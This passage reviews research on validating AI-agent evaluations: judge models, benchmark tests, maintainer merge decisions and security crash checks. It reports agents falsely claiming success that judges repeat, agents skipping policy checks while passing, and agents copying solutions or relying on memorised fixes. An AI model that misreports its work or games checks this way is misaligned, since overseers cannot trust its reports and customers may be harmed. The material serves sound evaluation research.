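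Advani asked five judge models to distinguish these false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Chance is 0.5. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 with the transcript alone. Adding the task's requirements raised its score only slightly, to 0.63.

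Advani argues that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. That is probably part of the reason, but removing the agent's last message raised the same judge's score only to 0.64. The test was also unusually hard because Advani identified false successes by phrases such as "successfully", which left out the failures that agents had admitted. The scores therefore show how judges handle the most misleading failures, not failures in general.

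### Web tasks, where fixed rules reject good work

The state check came closest to the annotators in Im's study, but execution-based checks do worse on web tasks. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, from five benchmarks that involve shopping, posting on forums or using office software. Six experts, all web-agent researchers, labelled the runs for success, side effects and needless repetition. On a subset that two of them labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

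The benchmarks' own rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule rejected the answer because it allowed only the park's name. When the rules accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time.

The 12 AI judges had the opposite problem: they often accepted failed runs. The most precise judge accepted 83.1% of the successful runs, but only 69.8% of the runs it accepted were successful. As in customer service, the agent's own account could mislead the judge. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter but said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent was asked to buy a box of cereal and only put one in the cart, but the judge counted this as a purchase.

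These errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The rules put their success rates at 25.6% and 29.5%, and a GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. Both methods wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL first, even though the rules underestimated the success rates and the judge overestimated them.

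Newer judges err more toward strictness. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on AgentRewardBench, including GPT-5.6 and a Claude Opus model. The judges accepted only 35–65% of the successful runs, though 77–89% of the runs they accepted were successful. These results are close to those of the fixed rules. A developer who corrects for leniency in one model may therefore have to correct for strictness in the next.

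The expert labels contain errors too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert re-examined 30 of the better runs that AgentRewardBench counted as successes and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. If the original experts were often this generous, some of the runs that the rules seemed to reject wrongly were real failures, and the 55.9% figure understates how well the rules perform. However, only one person did this review, and the sample was small.

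### Correct final states that hide policy violations

A state check can also be too lenient. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the final state is correct and the run passes, even though the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied.

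To find such cases, Rabinovich and colleagues had a language model turn the airline policy into code that tests whether each database write is allowed. They then searched the log to see whether the agent had retrieved the facts the code needed before making each write. Across six agent models, 8–17% of the runs that contained writes ended in the correct state even though the agent had skipped a required check. The most commonly skipped check was confirming that a new flight was available before changing to it.

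These figures depend on a second piece of generated code, which searches the log. The study used a version written by Claude Sonnet 4, which perfectly matched one researcher's labels of about 400 runs. Most of the violations reported by GPT-5.1 Codex's version were false alarms.

Counting individual writes gives higher figures. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in passing runs, a standard agent skipped a required check before 25.4% of its airline writes and 47.6% of its retail writes.

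Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a broader definition that also covers what the agent tells the customer. An agent that makes the correct refund but invents a policy to justify it would pass a database check. They gave a GPT-5 judge the policy, the transcript and the answer key for runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The judge found violations in 27–78% of the successful runs, depending on the agent and the domain. Counting those runs as failures reversed the order of two agents in retail. Mistral Large 3's success rate fell from 68% to 16%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%.

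Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged in this way and confirmed about 94% of them. They didn't check the unflagged successes by hand, so the number of violations the judge missed is unknown. Still, the result makes it more plausible that GPT-5.6 Sol was sometimes right to reject runs that Im's annotators had approved, because here too a capable judge given the policy rejected many runs with a correct final state, and human readers who looked at the procedure mostly agreed with the judge.

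People may also disagree about which omissions matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that earned full marks from the state check but lost points under a procedural one, partly because the agent cancelled a booking without reopening it to confirm the change. That is much less serious than failing to check whether the cancellation was allowed. *The Art of Building Verifiers* found that AI judges agreed with human labels less on how an agent worked than on what it achieved, and attributes this to process being more subjective to judge. Some skipped checks cause clear harm only when a customer gives false information, so a benchmark whose simulated customers tell the truth can't measure that harm from the final state.

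## Software patches judged by tests and by maintainers

Software projects routinely judge changes with both an execution-based check and a panel of experts. A developer who wants to change a project submits a patch, usually as a pull request on a site such as GitHub, where others can comment and ask for revisions. Automated tests run the changed code. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project, then decide whether to merge the patch into the main code. Because they have to maintain the code afterwards, they may turn down a working patch that is hard to read or does not follow the project's conventions.

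Coding benchmarks mostly judge patches by running tests, without review by maintainers. SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies used as a standard measure of coding agents from 2024, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets an issue (a bug report or a request) and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests. Its patch passes if it satisfies tests that the old code failed and doesn't break tests that the old code passed.

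### Maintainers reviewing patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of how many of these patches maintainers would merge. It recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 issues, written by five models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

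The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in private copies of their projects, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, though a maintainer might still have recognized a model's style. The blinding matters because reviewers may treat AI-written code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. That could reflect weaker code, suspicion of AI, or both.

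The projects' automated build checks would not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. That made the review slightly more generous than usual.

METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

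### Adjusting for the 68%

If maintainers turn down a third of the work that their own projects once merged, it would be unfair to hold agents to 100%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by the rate for the human patches. In its worked example, maintainers merge 34% of a model's patches:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

The test pass rates need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected.

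After the adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to recover the approximate averages behind them. If $T$ is the test pass rate and $M$ the unadjusted merge rate, then

$$T - M = 34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives $M \approx 22.7$ and $T \approx 57.6$. The agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Among patches that passed the tests, the merge rate was therefore about 39%, or 58% adjusted. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after adjustment. On these averages it is 42%.

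The adjustment treats every rejected human patch as noise in the reviewing. It gives the right answer if maintainers also accept 68% of the acceptable AI patches and never accept an unacceptable one. Suppose instead that they accept a share $f$ of the unacceptable patches. If $m$ is the share of passing patches they merge and $q$ the share that is really acceptable, then

$$m = 0.68\,q + f(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{m - f}{0.68 - f}$$

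With $m = 0.394$ and $f = 0$, $q$ is 58%, as before. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten ($f = 0.1$), $q$ falls to 51%. The adjustment could also be too small. Some maintainers may have recognized human patches from their project's history and accepted them for that reason, which would make the 68% too high.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 15 points at one end of that interval and 29 at the other, so it remains, but its size is less certain than the published standard error of 2.7 suggests.

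### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

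Functional rejections are stronger evidence against the tests than style rejections, because a test suite is meant to detect patches that don't work, not to measure style. However, some of the reported bugs may not have been real, since the maintainers reviewed the patches without running the projects' tests.

METR also tried a looser criterion, counting a patch as good if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this bar. The agents' scores were again roughly half their test scores, so minor objections to nearly finished patches can't explain most of the gap.

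The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

The evidence on trends is much weaker and doesn't establish whether the gap between test pass rates and merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn it reversed.

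METR does not claim that the agents could not write mergeable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises, and better prompting might have fixed many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025 and is now several generations old. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, pointed out that even large shortfalls close quickly at the current rate of progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The finding that a passing test and a maintainer's approval are different measurements should still hold for newer models.

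### Good patches that the tests reject

METR looked mainly at patches that had passed the tests, so it could find false positives but hardly any false negatives. It assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch the tests rejected. As a partial check, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found a patch worth merging for only one issue. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and even in a random sample of 27 issues, this result would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 18%.

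A few weeks earlier, on February 23, OpenAI had published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reported a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the tasks that o3 solved.

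In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the tests crash. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three bugs.

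Tests like these also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the web framework Django. An agent relying only on the description would probably have failed.

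METR found one wrongly rejected patch in 27 issues, while OpenAI found faulty tests in more than half of its sample. The results differ mostly because the two audits counted different things. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely, and asked whether a correct solution could fail. METR asked whether a particular failing patch deserved merging. A patch that fails because of a function name may have other faults that a maintainer would reject it for. Its failure is then a false negative if the reference standard is correct behavior, but a correct rejection if the standard is whether a maintainer would merge it.

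### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation in a post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The post appeared after mid-June 2026, by which time the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

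An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and earlier model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents with access to the code and the ability to run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming a judgment from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis.

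The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two groups' categories overlapped in 74% of cases. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected, so any broken tasks among them would raise the figures.

The faults fall into four groups, which produce different errors. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's two audits, The Decoder's report, and *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The last is an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark.

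| Fault | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The pylint tests need a function with a name the issue doesn't give | False negative |
| Underspecified prompt | The SymPy description covers one bug and the tests cover three | False negative |
| Low-coverage tests | Users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supply one | False positive |
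| Misleading prompt | A task from the OpenLibrary project asks for one space and the test expects two | False negative |

A misleading prompt can also cause a false positive, because a patch that ignores the instructions may pass. The independent audit describes a worse case from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The original developers wrote an "is not one of" comparison that behaved exactly like "is one of". The benchmark's tests predate their fix, so an agent has to reproduce the bug to pass.

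The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%, about 30. This is probably because lenient tests are harder to detect. An overly strict test fails good patches, but a lenient one produces only passes, so someone has to compare the tests with the request to notice what the tests leave out. The initial filter drew on records of failed attempts, so it could also have missed lenient tests. The independent audit, which sampled at random and relied on Claude for much of the analysis, found lenient tests to be very common.

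A broken task doesn't always give a wrong verdict. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if about 30% of its tasks are broken, at least 10% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that those models passed. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes. Other agents may have guessed the hidden requirement, and Artificial Analysis found some that had copied the solution from the project's history. Adding or subtracting 30 points therefore can't correct a score of 80%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

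### Code that works and code that maintainers would merge

Better tests would close some of the gap that METR found. SWE-ABS added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, and these reject 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best agents. METR's maintainers rejected about 61% of passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment. The figures cover different agents and projects, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that maintainers object to many problems that even careful tests of behavior would miss.

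*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a patch. One task asks for a helper function that prints every warning in a C++ program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the right text, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its output, the first line of each of these warnings will go to one place and the rest to another. No test of what the program does today could detect this problem, but the maintainers' criteria make it a reason to reject the patch.

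FrontierCode uses tests to check a patch's behavior and a language model to grade qualities such as readability against the maintainers' criteria. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. The criteria are much better instructions for an AI judge than "would you merge this?", but the judge still has to apply them, and the FrontierCode announcement doesn't report how often the judge's verdicts match the maintainers' on the same patches.

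Past merges are also an imperfect guide to good code. In 80% of tasks in the October version of the benchmark, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its reviewers often found subtle flaws in the merged code, and in one case a security vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%.

### AI reviewers checked against tests and people

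AI judges already review a lot of code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests that AI agents had both written and reviewed. How good these reviewers look depends heavily on the reference standard used to evaluate them.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The models could read the code and write and run their own tests, but couldn't see the benchmark's tests or the official fix. The reference labels came from the SWE-ABS tests. After data collection, the researchers checked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. The most accurate setting, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, rejected only 2 of the correct patches but accepted 25 of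 the wrong ones. These counts give a kappa of about 0.44 with the labels.

This reviewer may be less lenient than it looks, because the official fix shaped the stronger tests. A further analysis concluded that 32 of the 55 wrong patches may have failed over behavior that the issue never asked for, and found only 6 in which the issue clearly required the tested behavior. Opus accepted 25 of the wrong patches, and in 14 of those its comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. It had been told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters, so it apparently disagreed with the reference about whether these defects mattered. Claude models made these classifications and nobody checked them by hand, so the proportions are tentative. Shen also develops a tool that uses AI reviewers.

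Opus's memory of the official fixes may also have affected its verdicts. It could reproduce about two thirds of the lines changed in those fixes from the issue text alone. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches when its reviews drew on such memories, compared with 46% when they did not. The difference might be explained by harder patches in the first group, but a judge tested on famous public code may still perform differently on a company's private code.

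*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) shows how far a reference can move a judge's score in the other direction. Six AI reviewers decided whether programs were correct. Under an earlier study's scoring of its published test items, they wrongly rejected 41.9% of the programs labeled correct, compared with 10.6% on audited items. Some of the drop comes from how the researchers read the reviewers' answers, but many of the programs counted as wrongly rejected were in fact defective.

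Using people as the reference is also difficult, because they agree poorly on patches unless they share a rubric, as Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. They describe a judge that grades bug fixes with a rubric that experts have refined for each bug. The judge's kappa with human raters was 0.75 on the 70% of patches where the raters were unanimous, and 0.57 on all 115.

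*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) comes closer to the maintainers' own view by comparing AI reviewers' comments with those that human reviewers made on 350 real pull requests. Eight leading models, shown just the changed lines, raised only 15–31% of the problems that the human reviewers had flagged. This figure measures overlap between comments, however, and a reviewer could miss most of a maintainer's remarks about naming and still make the right decision on the patch, or make every remark and then wrongly approve it. None of these studies compares an AI judge with maintainers' blinded merge decisions, though METR's design would allow it.

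### Problems with using merge decisions

Ordinary projects record millions of merge decisions, and using these as the reference would cost much less than hiring maintainers to judge patches. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, far above the rate in METR's study. The merge rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex.

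This is not a reliable ranking of the agents, because they work on different tasks in different projects and their users can discard bad patches before anyone else sees them. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests. They found that projects typically merged Codex's pull requests with minimal discussion, while reviewers more often asked for changes to Copilot's. They conclude that the outcome alone doesn't show how capable an agent is.

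A merge may also mean that nobody looked closely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' patches meant to make software faster. Only one in nine included a performance test, and most of the tests that projects merged along with the fixes also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't have shown that the fixes worked. Later reversals can supply some of the missing evidence. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that projects reversed Codex's changes about half as often as human ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. As AI reviewers spread, they also increasingly influence the merge records that someone might want to check them against.

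### Which standard to use

The right reference depends on how the judge's verdicts will be used. If a company wants to know whether an agent fixes bugs, it should check the judge against tests that engineers have audited for strictness and coverage. If it wants to know how much reviewing and rewriting the agent will save its developers, it should check the judge against the developers' decisions. The same judge can agree well with one reference and poorly with the other, as the C++ warnings illustrate.

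Maintainers' decisions are also too noisy to use one at a time. METR's adjustment assumes that 58% of the passing patches are acceptable and that maintainers accept 68% of those and no others. Under that assumption, a judge that accepted exactly the acceptable patches would agree with maintainers on only 81% of the passing patches, with a kappa of 0.64. It would also accept 31% of the patches they reject. Making the judge stricter to remove these apparent false positives would make it less accurate.

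Having several maintainers review each patch would help to separate noise from real objections. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between its two reviewers, so there is no figure for how often maintainers of one project agree. It did record the reason for each rejection. A patch rejected for a bug fails both as working code and as a patch a maintainer would accept, while one rejected for its style may still count as working code. An AI judge could assess separately whether a patch works and whether a maintainer would accept it, and developers could check each answer against the matching verdict.

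Some parts of the decision, such as whether the code is structurally valid, don't need a judge. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 cases where two developers' changes had conflicted and people had labelled the attempted solutions. The judge accepted 64.6% of the solutions people had approved and none that they had rejected. But when it was used on solutions written by language models, it accepted four of the five that failed a simple automatic check of structural validity.

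## Security findings judged by crashes, patched builds and reviewers

Checking a report of a security flaw takes much more work than writing one. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. But many flaws can be demonstrated with an input that crashes the software, so security benchmarks rely heavily on execution-based checks.

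### The differential check

CyberGym, the best-known of these benchmarks, contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. All are errors that automatic tools can detect while the program runs, mostly reading or writing memory that the program shouldn't touch. For each flaw, the agent gets a short description and the source code from before the fix, and has to produce a proof-of-concept input, a file that triggers the flaw.

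CyberGym runs this input on two builds (compiled versions) of the program, one from before the fix and one from after it. Both contain sanitizers, which are added checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. The input passes if it crashes the vulnerable build $V$ but not the fixed build $F$:

$$\text{pass}(x) = \text{crash}(V, x) \ \text{and not} \ \text{crash}(F, x)$$

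Running each input on the fixed build as well excludes inputs that crash both versions. *CyberFactory* (2026) points out that the check is automatic, so an agent can test its attempts without human supervision.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *CyberGym* that a pass means the input "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses". But a pass shows only that the two builds behave differently on that input. If the patched build also fixes other flaws, the input may have triggered one of those instead. A pass also doesn't show whether an attacker could use the flaw. *CyberBinGym* (2026) makes both points, noting that the check looks at how the program exits, not at which flaw caused the exit.

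These gaps mattered less when agents rarely passed. The best result in the original study was 22.0%, but an audit, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026), found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks. At that level, errors in the check can be as large as the differences between leading agents.

### Passing with the wrong bug

Ding and Wu examined the 1,435 final inputs from GLM-5.3 that crashed the vulnerable build. They checked whether each input had triggered the same flaw as the one in the task's original crash report.

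| Cause of the crash | Passed the check | Rejected because the fixed build crashed too |
|---|---|---|
| Target flaw | 1,187 | 20 |
| Different flaw | 89 | 124 |
| Not enough evidence | 10 | 5 |

If these verdicts are right, the check accepted 98% of the inputs that triggered the target, but also 42% of those that triggered something else. Counting only confirmed hits on the target lowers GLM-5.3's score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

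One wrong pass came from HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text. The target flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font data, but GLM-5.3's input crashed the code for another kind. It passed because the fixed build also happened to repair that second flaw. A wrong rejection came from rawspeed, which decodes camera images. The official fix added a missing check to one branch of the code but not to a similar one. GLM-5.3's input triggered the target flaw in the vulnerable build, but it also crashed the fixed build, apparently through the unrepaired branch.

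Ding and Wu found conflicts in the materials of 338 tasks (22.4%), a problem similar to faulty unit tests in coding benchmarks. In 110 of these tasks, the description and the patch both concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report. GLM-5.3 passed 70 of the 110, and 28 of those passes involved a flaw other than the target. An agent that followed the description may have done what it was asked, so Ding and Wu want benchmarks to state whether they require the original flaw or any flaw that fits the description. Repairing the materials would not prevent all such mismatches, because 39 of the 1,052 passes on apparently consistent tasks also involved a different flaw.

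The counts are tentative, since nobody has validated the verdicts behind them against independent human labels. A program accepted 782 passing inputs as hits because their crash reports closely matched the original, and an AI judge decided nearly all the remaining cases that had usable crash reports. The HarfBuzz case shows that wrong passes happen, but the 42% figure depends on the AI judge being right.

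A rejected input can also be more valuable than one that passes. Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed supposedly fixed builds. They investigated these inputs, discovered nine previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete patches, and replaced the affected fixed builds in the benchmark.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) still uses this check. It gives agents no description of the bug, so a pass can mean only that the agent found some flaw that the fixed build no longer has. That is a reasonable test of finding bugs, but not of reproducing a particular one.

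### A judge with evidence from three builds

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to decide which flaw a crash comes from. Six agent setups tried to trigger 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The grader runs each input on the vulnerable build, the fixed build and the latest version. The judge gets the input, the results of all three runs, and a description of the target flaw that includes the relevant source files and the expected type of error. It credits the input if the crash on the vulnerable build matches the target flaw and the other two runs don't point to an unrelated bug.

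Lee and colleagues compared this judge with two fixed rules. A crash-only rule credits any crash of the vulnerable build. A strict rule also requires the fixed build to exit cleanly. The table's middle columns cover GPT-5.5's run on 137 Linux flaws, 106 of which it actually triggered. The kappas and the rules' false-positive totals are calculated from the published counts.

| Grader | Credited | False positives | False negatives | Kappa | False positives, all runs | False negatives, all runs |
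|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-only rule | 116 | 10 | 0 | 0.76 | 117 | 0 |
| Strict rule | 52 | 2 | 56 | 0.25 | 29 | 204 |
| Judge | 102 | 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 4 | 13 |

The strict rule accepted only 50 of the 106 valid inputs. It rejected valid inputs when the fixed build ended with a harmless error code, when the test environment failed, or when the official patch left a related crash unfixed. The judge accepted 49 of the 56 valid inputs that the strict rule rejected.

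Most of the difference between agents also disappeared under the strict rule. On V8, GPT-5.5 triggered 49 flaws, GPT-5.4 triggered 36 and Claude Opus 4.6 triggered 23, but they received credit for 18, 16 and 17 respectively.

Across all runs, the crash-only rule made 117 errors and the judge made 17, although each made ten in GPT-5.5's Linux run. The rule ignores where a crash occurs, so it most overstates the scores of agents that often crashed the software in the wrong place.

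The comparison is somewhat unfair to execution-based checks. CyberGym requires only that the fixed build not produce a sanitizer crash, so it wouldn't reject an input over a harmless error code, and the 56 misses are not an estimate of what it misses. The judge also had the expected files and error type, which the rules didn't use. Lee and colleagues tested a more flexible rule that used all three builds, and it still produced 61 false positives, but they didn't test one that compared the crash with the target's file and error type. The judge made no errors on the two JavaScript engines, which they attribute to crash reports that name the exact file and line. A program could probably do much of the work of matching those reports to the target too.

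The reference labels are not independent of the judge. The researchers manually reviewed every input the judge credited and every rejected input that crashed the vulnerable build. This review set the final labels and resolved the judge's disagreements with them. The reviewers apparently knew which verdict they were checking, so they may have deferred to plausible explanations. The published precision of 99.1% and recall of 97.2% may therefore be too high. A fairer test would have other experts label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.

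### Success messages in test scripts

Systems that reproduce known flaws often come with scripts that report their own success, for example by printing that the vulnerability was triggered. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, tested such scripts from a benchmark of 102 known flaws. In 30 cases, a script had produced a sign of success, such as a crash or a message, and Chen could rerun it on a patched build. Chen counted the sign as specific to the flaw only if it disappeared on the patched build, because a sign that persists after the flaw is fixed is not evidence of that flaw.

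| | Sign disappears on the patched build | Sign persists on the patched build |
|---|---|---|
| Script announces success | 6 | 11 |
| Script doesn't announce success | 4 | 9 |

Sensitivity is the share of genuine reproductions that the script announced, and specificity is the share of the other cases in which it made no announcement:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{6}{6+4} = 60\% \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{9}{9+11} = 45\%$$

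Ten of the 30 cases (33%) were genuine, as were six of the 17 (35%) in which the script reported success. The success message therefore carried almost no information about whether a case was genuine, and its kappa with the patched-build comparison is 0.04. A script that always reported failure would have been right in 20 of the 30 cases, while the real scripts were right in 15.

Chen describes three kinds of failure. Some scripts artificially forced a crash that would occur in any version of the software. Others mistook normal behavior, such as an error the program was designed to raise, for the flaw. A third group missed successful attacks because they looked for the wrong sign. In one case the attack worked, but the script was waiting for a file that nothing had created.

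Chen also ran 19 of the scripts with harmless input, and seven still showed the sign of success. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script contained the identifier of a different flaw from the one listed for it, so it could work and still support the wrong claim.

The sample is small, and the 95% intervals run from 31% to 83% for sensitivity and from 26% to 66% for specificity. All 30 cases come from one benchmark and had already produced some sign of success, so the figures don't describe such scripts in general. The patched builds are also an imperfect reference, because some relied on old software sources that no longer supply the fix. A sign may have persisted because the build was never properly patched, in which case specificity would be higher than 45%.

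More careful execution-based checks can do much better. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents introduce security flaws, re-ran 100 positive verdicts by hand on freshly installed software. Each flaw led to a real harm, such as exposing data or granting extra privileges, so there were no false positives. With 100 cases, the true share of false positives among such verdicts is probably below about 3%. The audit didn't include negative verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often the checks miss flaws.

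### When agents agree

Agarwal had AI agents look for flaws in security libraries and other software, and had other agents try to disprove each finding. In the first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the agents reported a flaw that would let an attacker learn about encrypted messages from the software's responses to altered ones. All ten agents assigned to review the finding, including one running on a stronger model, confirmed it. Agarwal says elsewhere that more than 80 agents endorsed it, but the whole campaign used 80 agents, and Agarwal mentions only the ten reviewers in the detailed account.

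The flaw didn't exist. The attack needed two kinds of failure to look different from outside, but another agent compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases and found that the software returned identical values for both. All the reviewers had made the same wrong assumption about how the code would behave, and none had run it.

The opposite happened with lcms2, a library for managing color in images. The reviewing agents unanimously rejected a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Another agent, assigned to search for other ways to reach the flaw, then found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough. The flaw later received an official identifier, CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal credits this agent with reversing the rejection in one passage and credits a human override in another, and both probably played a part.

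Ten agreeing agents seem persuasive because ten independent witnesses would be. Suppose that a fifth of candidate findings are real, and that a reviewer confirms 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. After $n$ independent confirmations, the odds that a finding is real are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{n}$$

One confirmation gives odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that the finding is real. Ten independent confirmations make it almost certain. But if the ten reviewers always make the same mistakes, their confirmations count as one and the chance is still 43%. Real agents fall between these extremes. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Agarwal cites, found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement among agents is therefore only weak evidence of validity, even though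 it is a sign of reliability.

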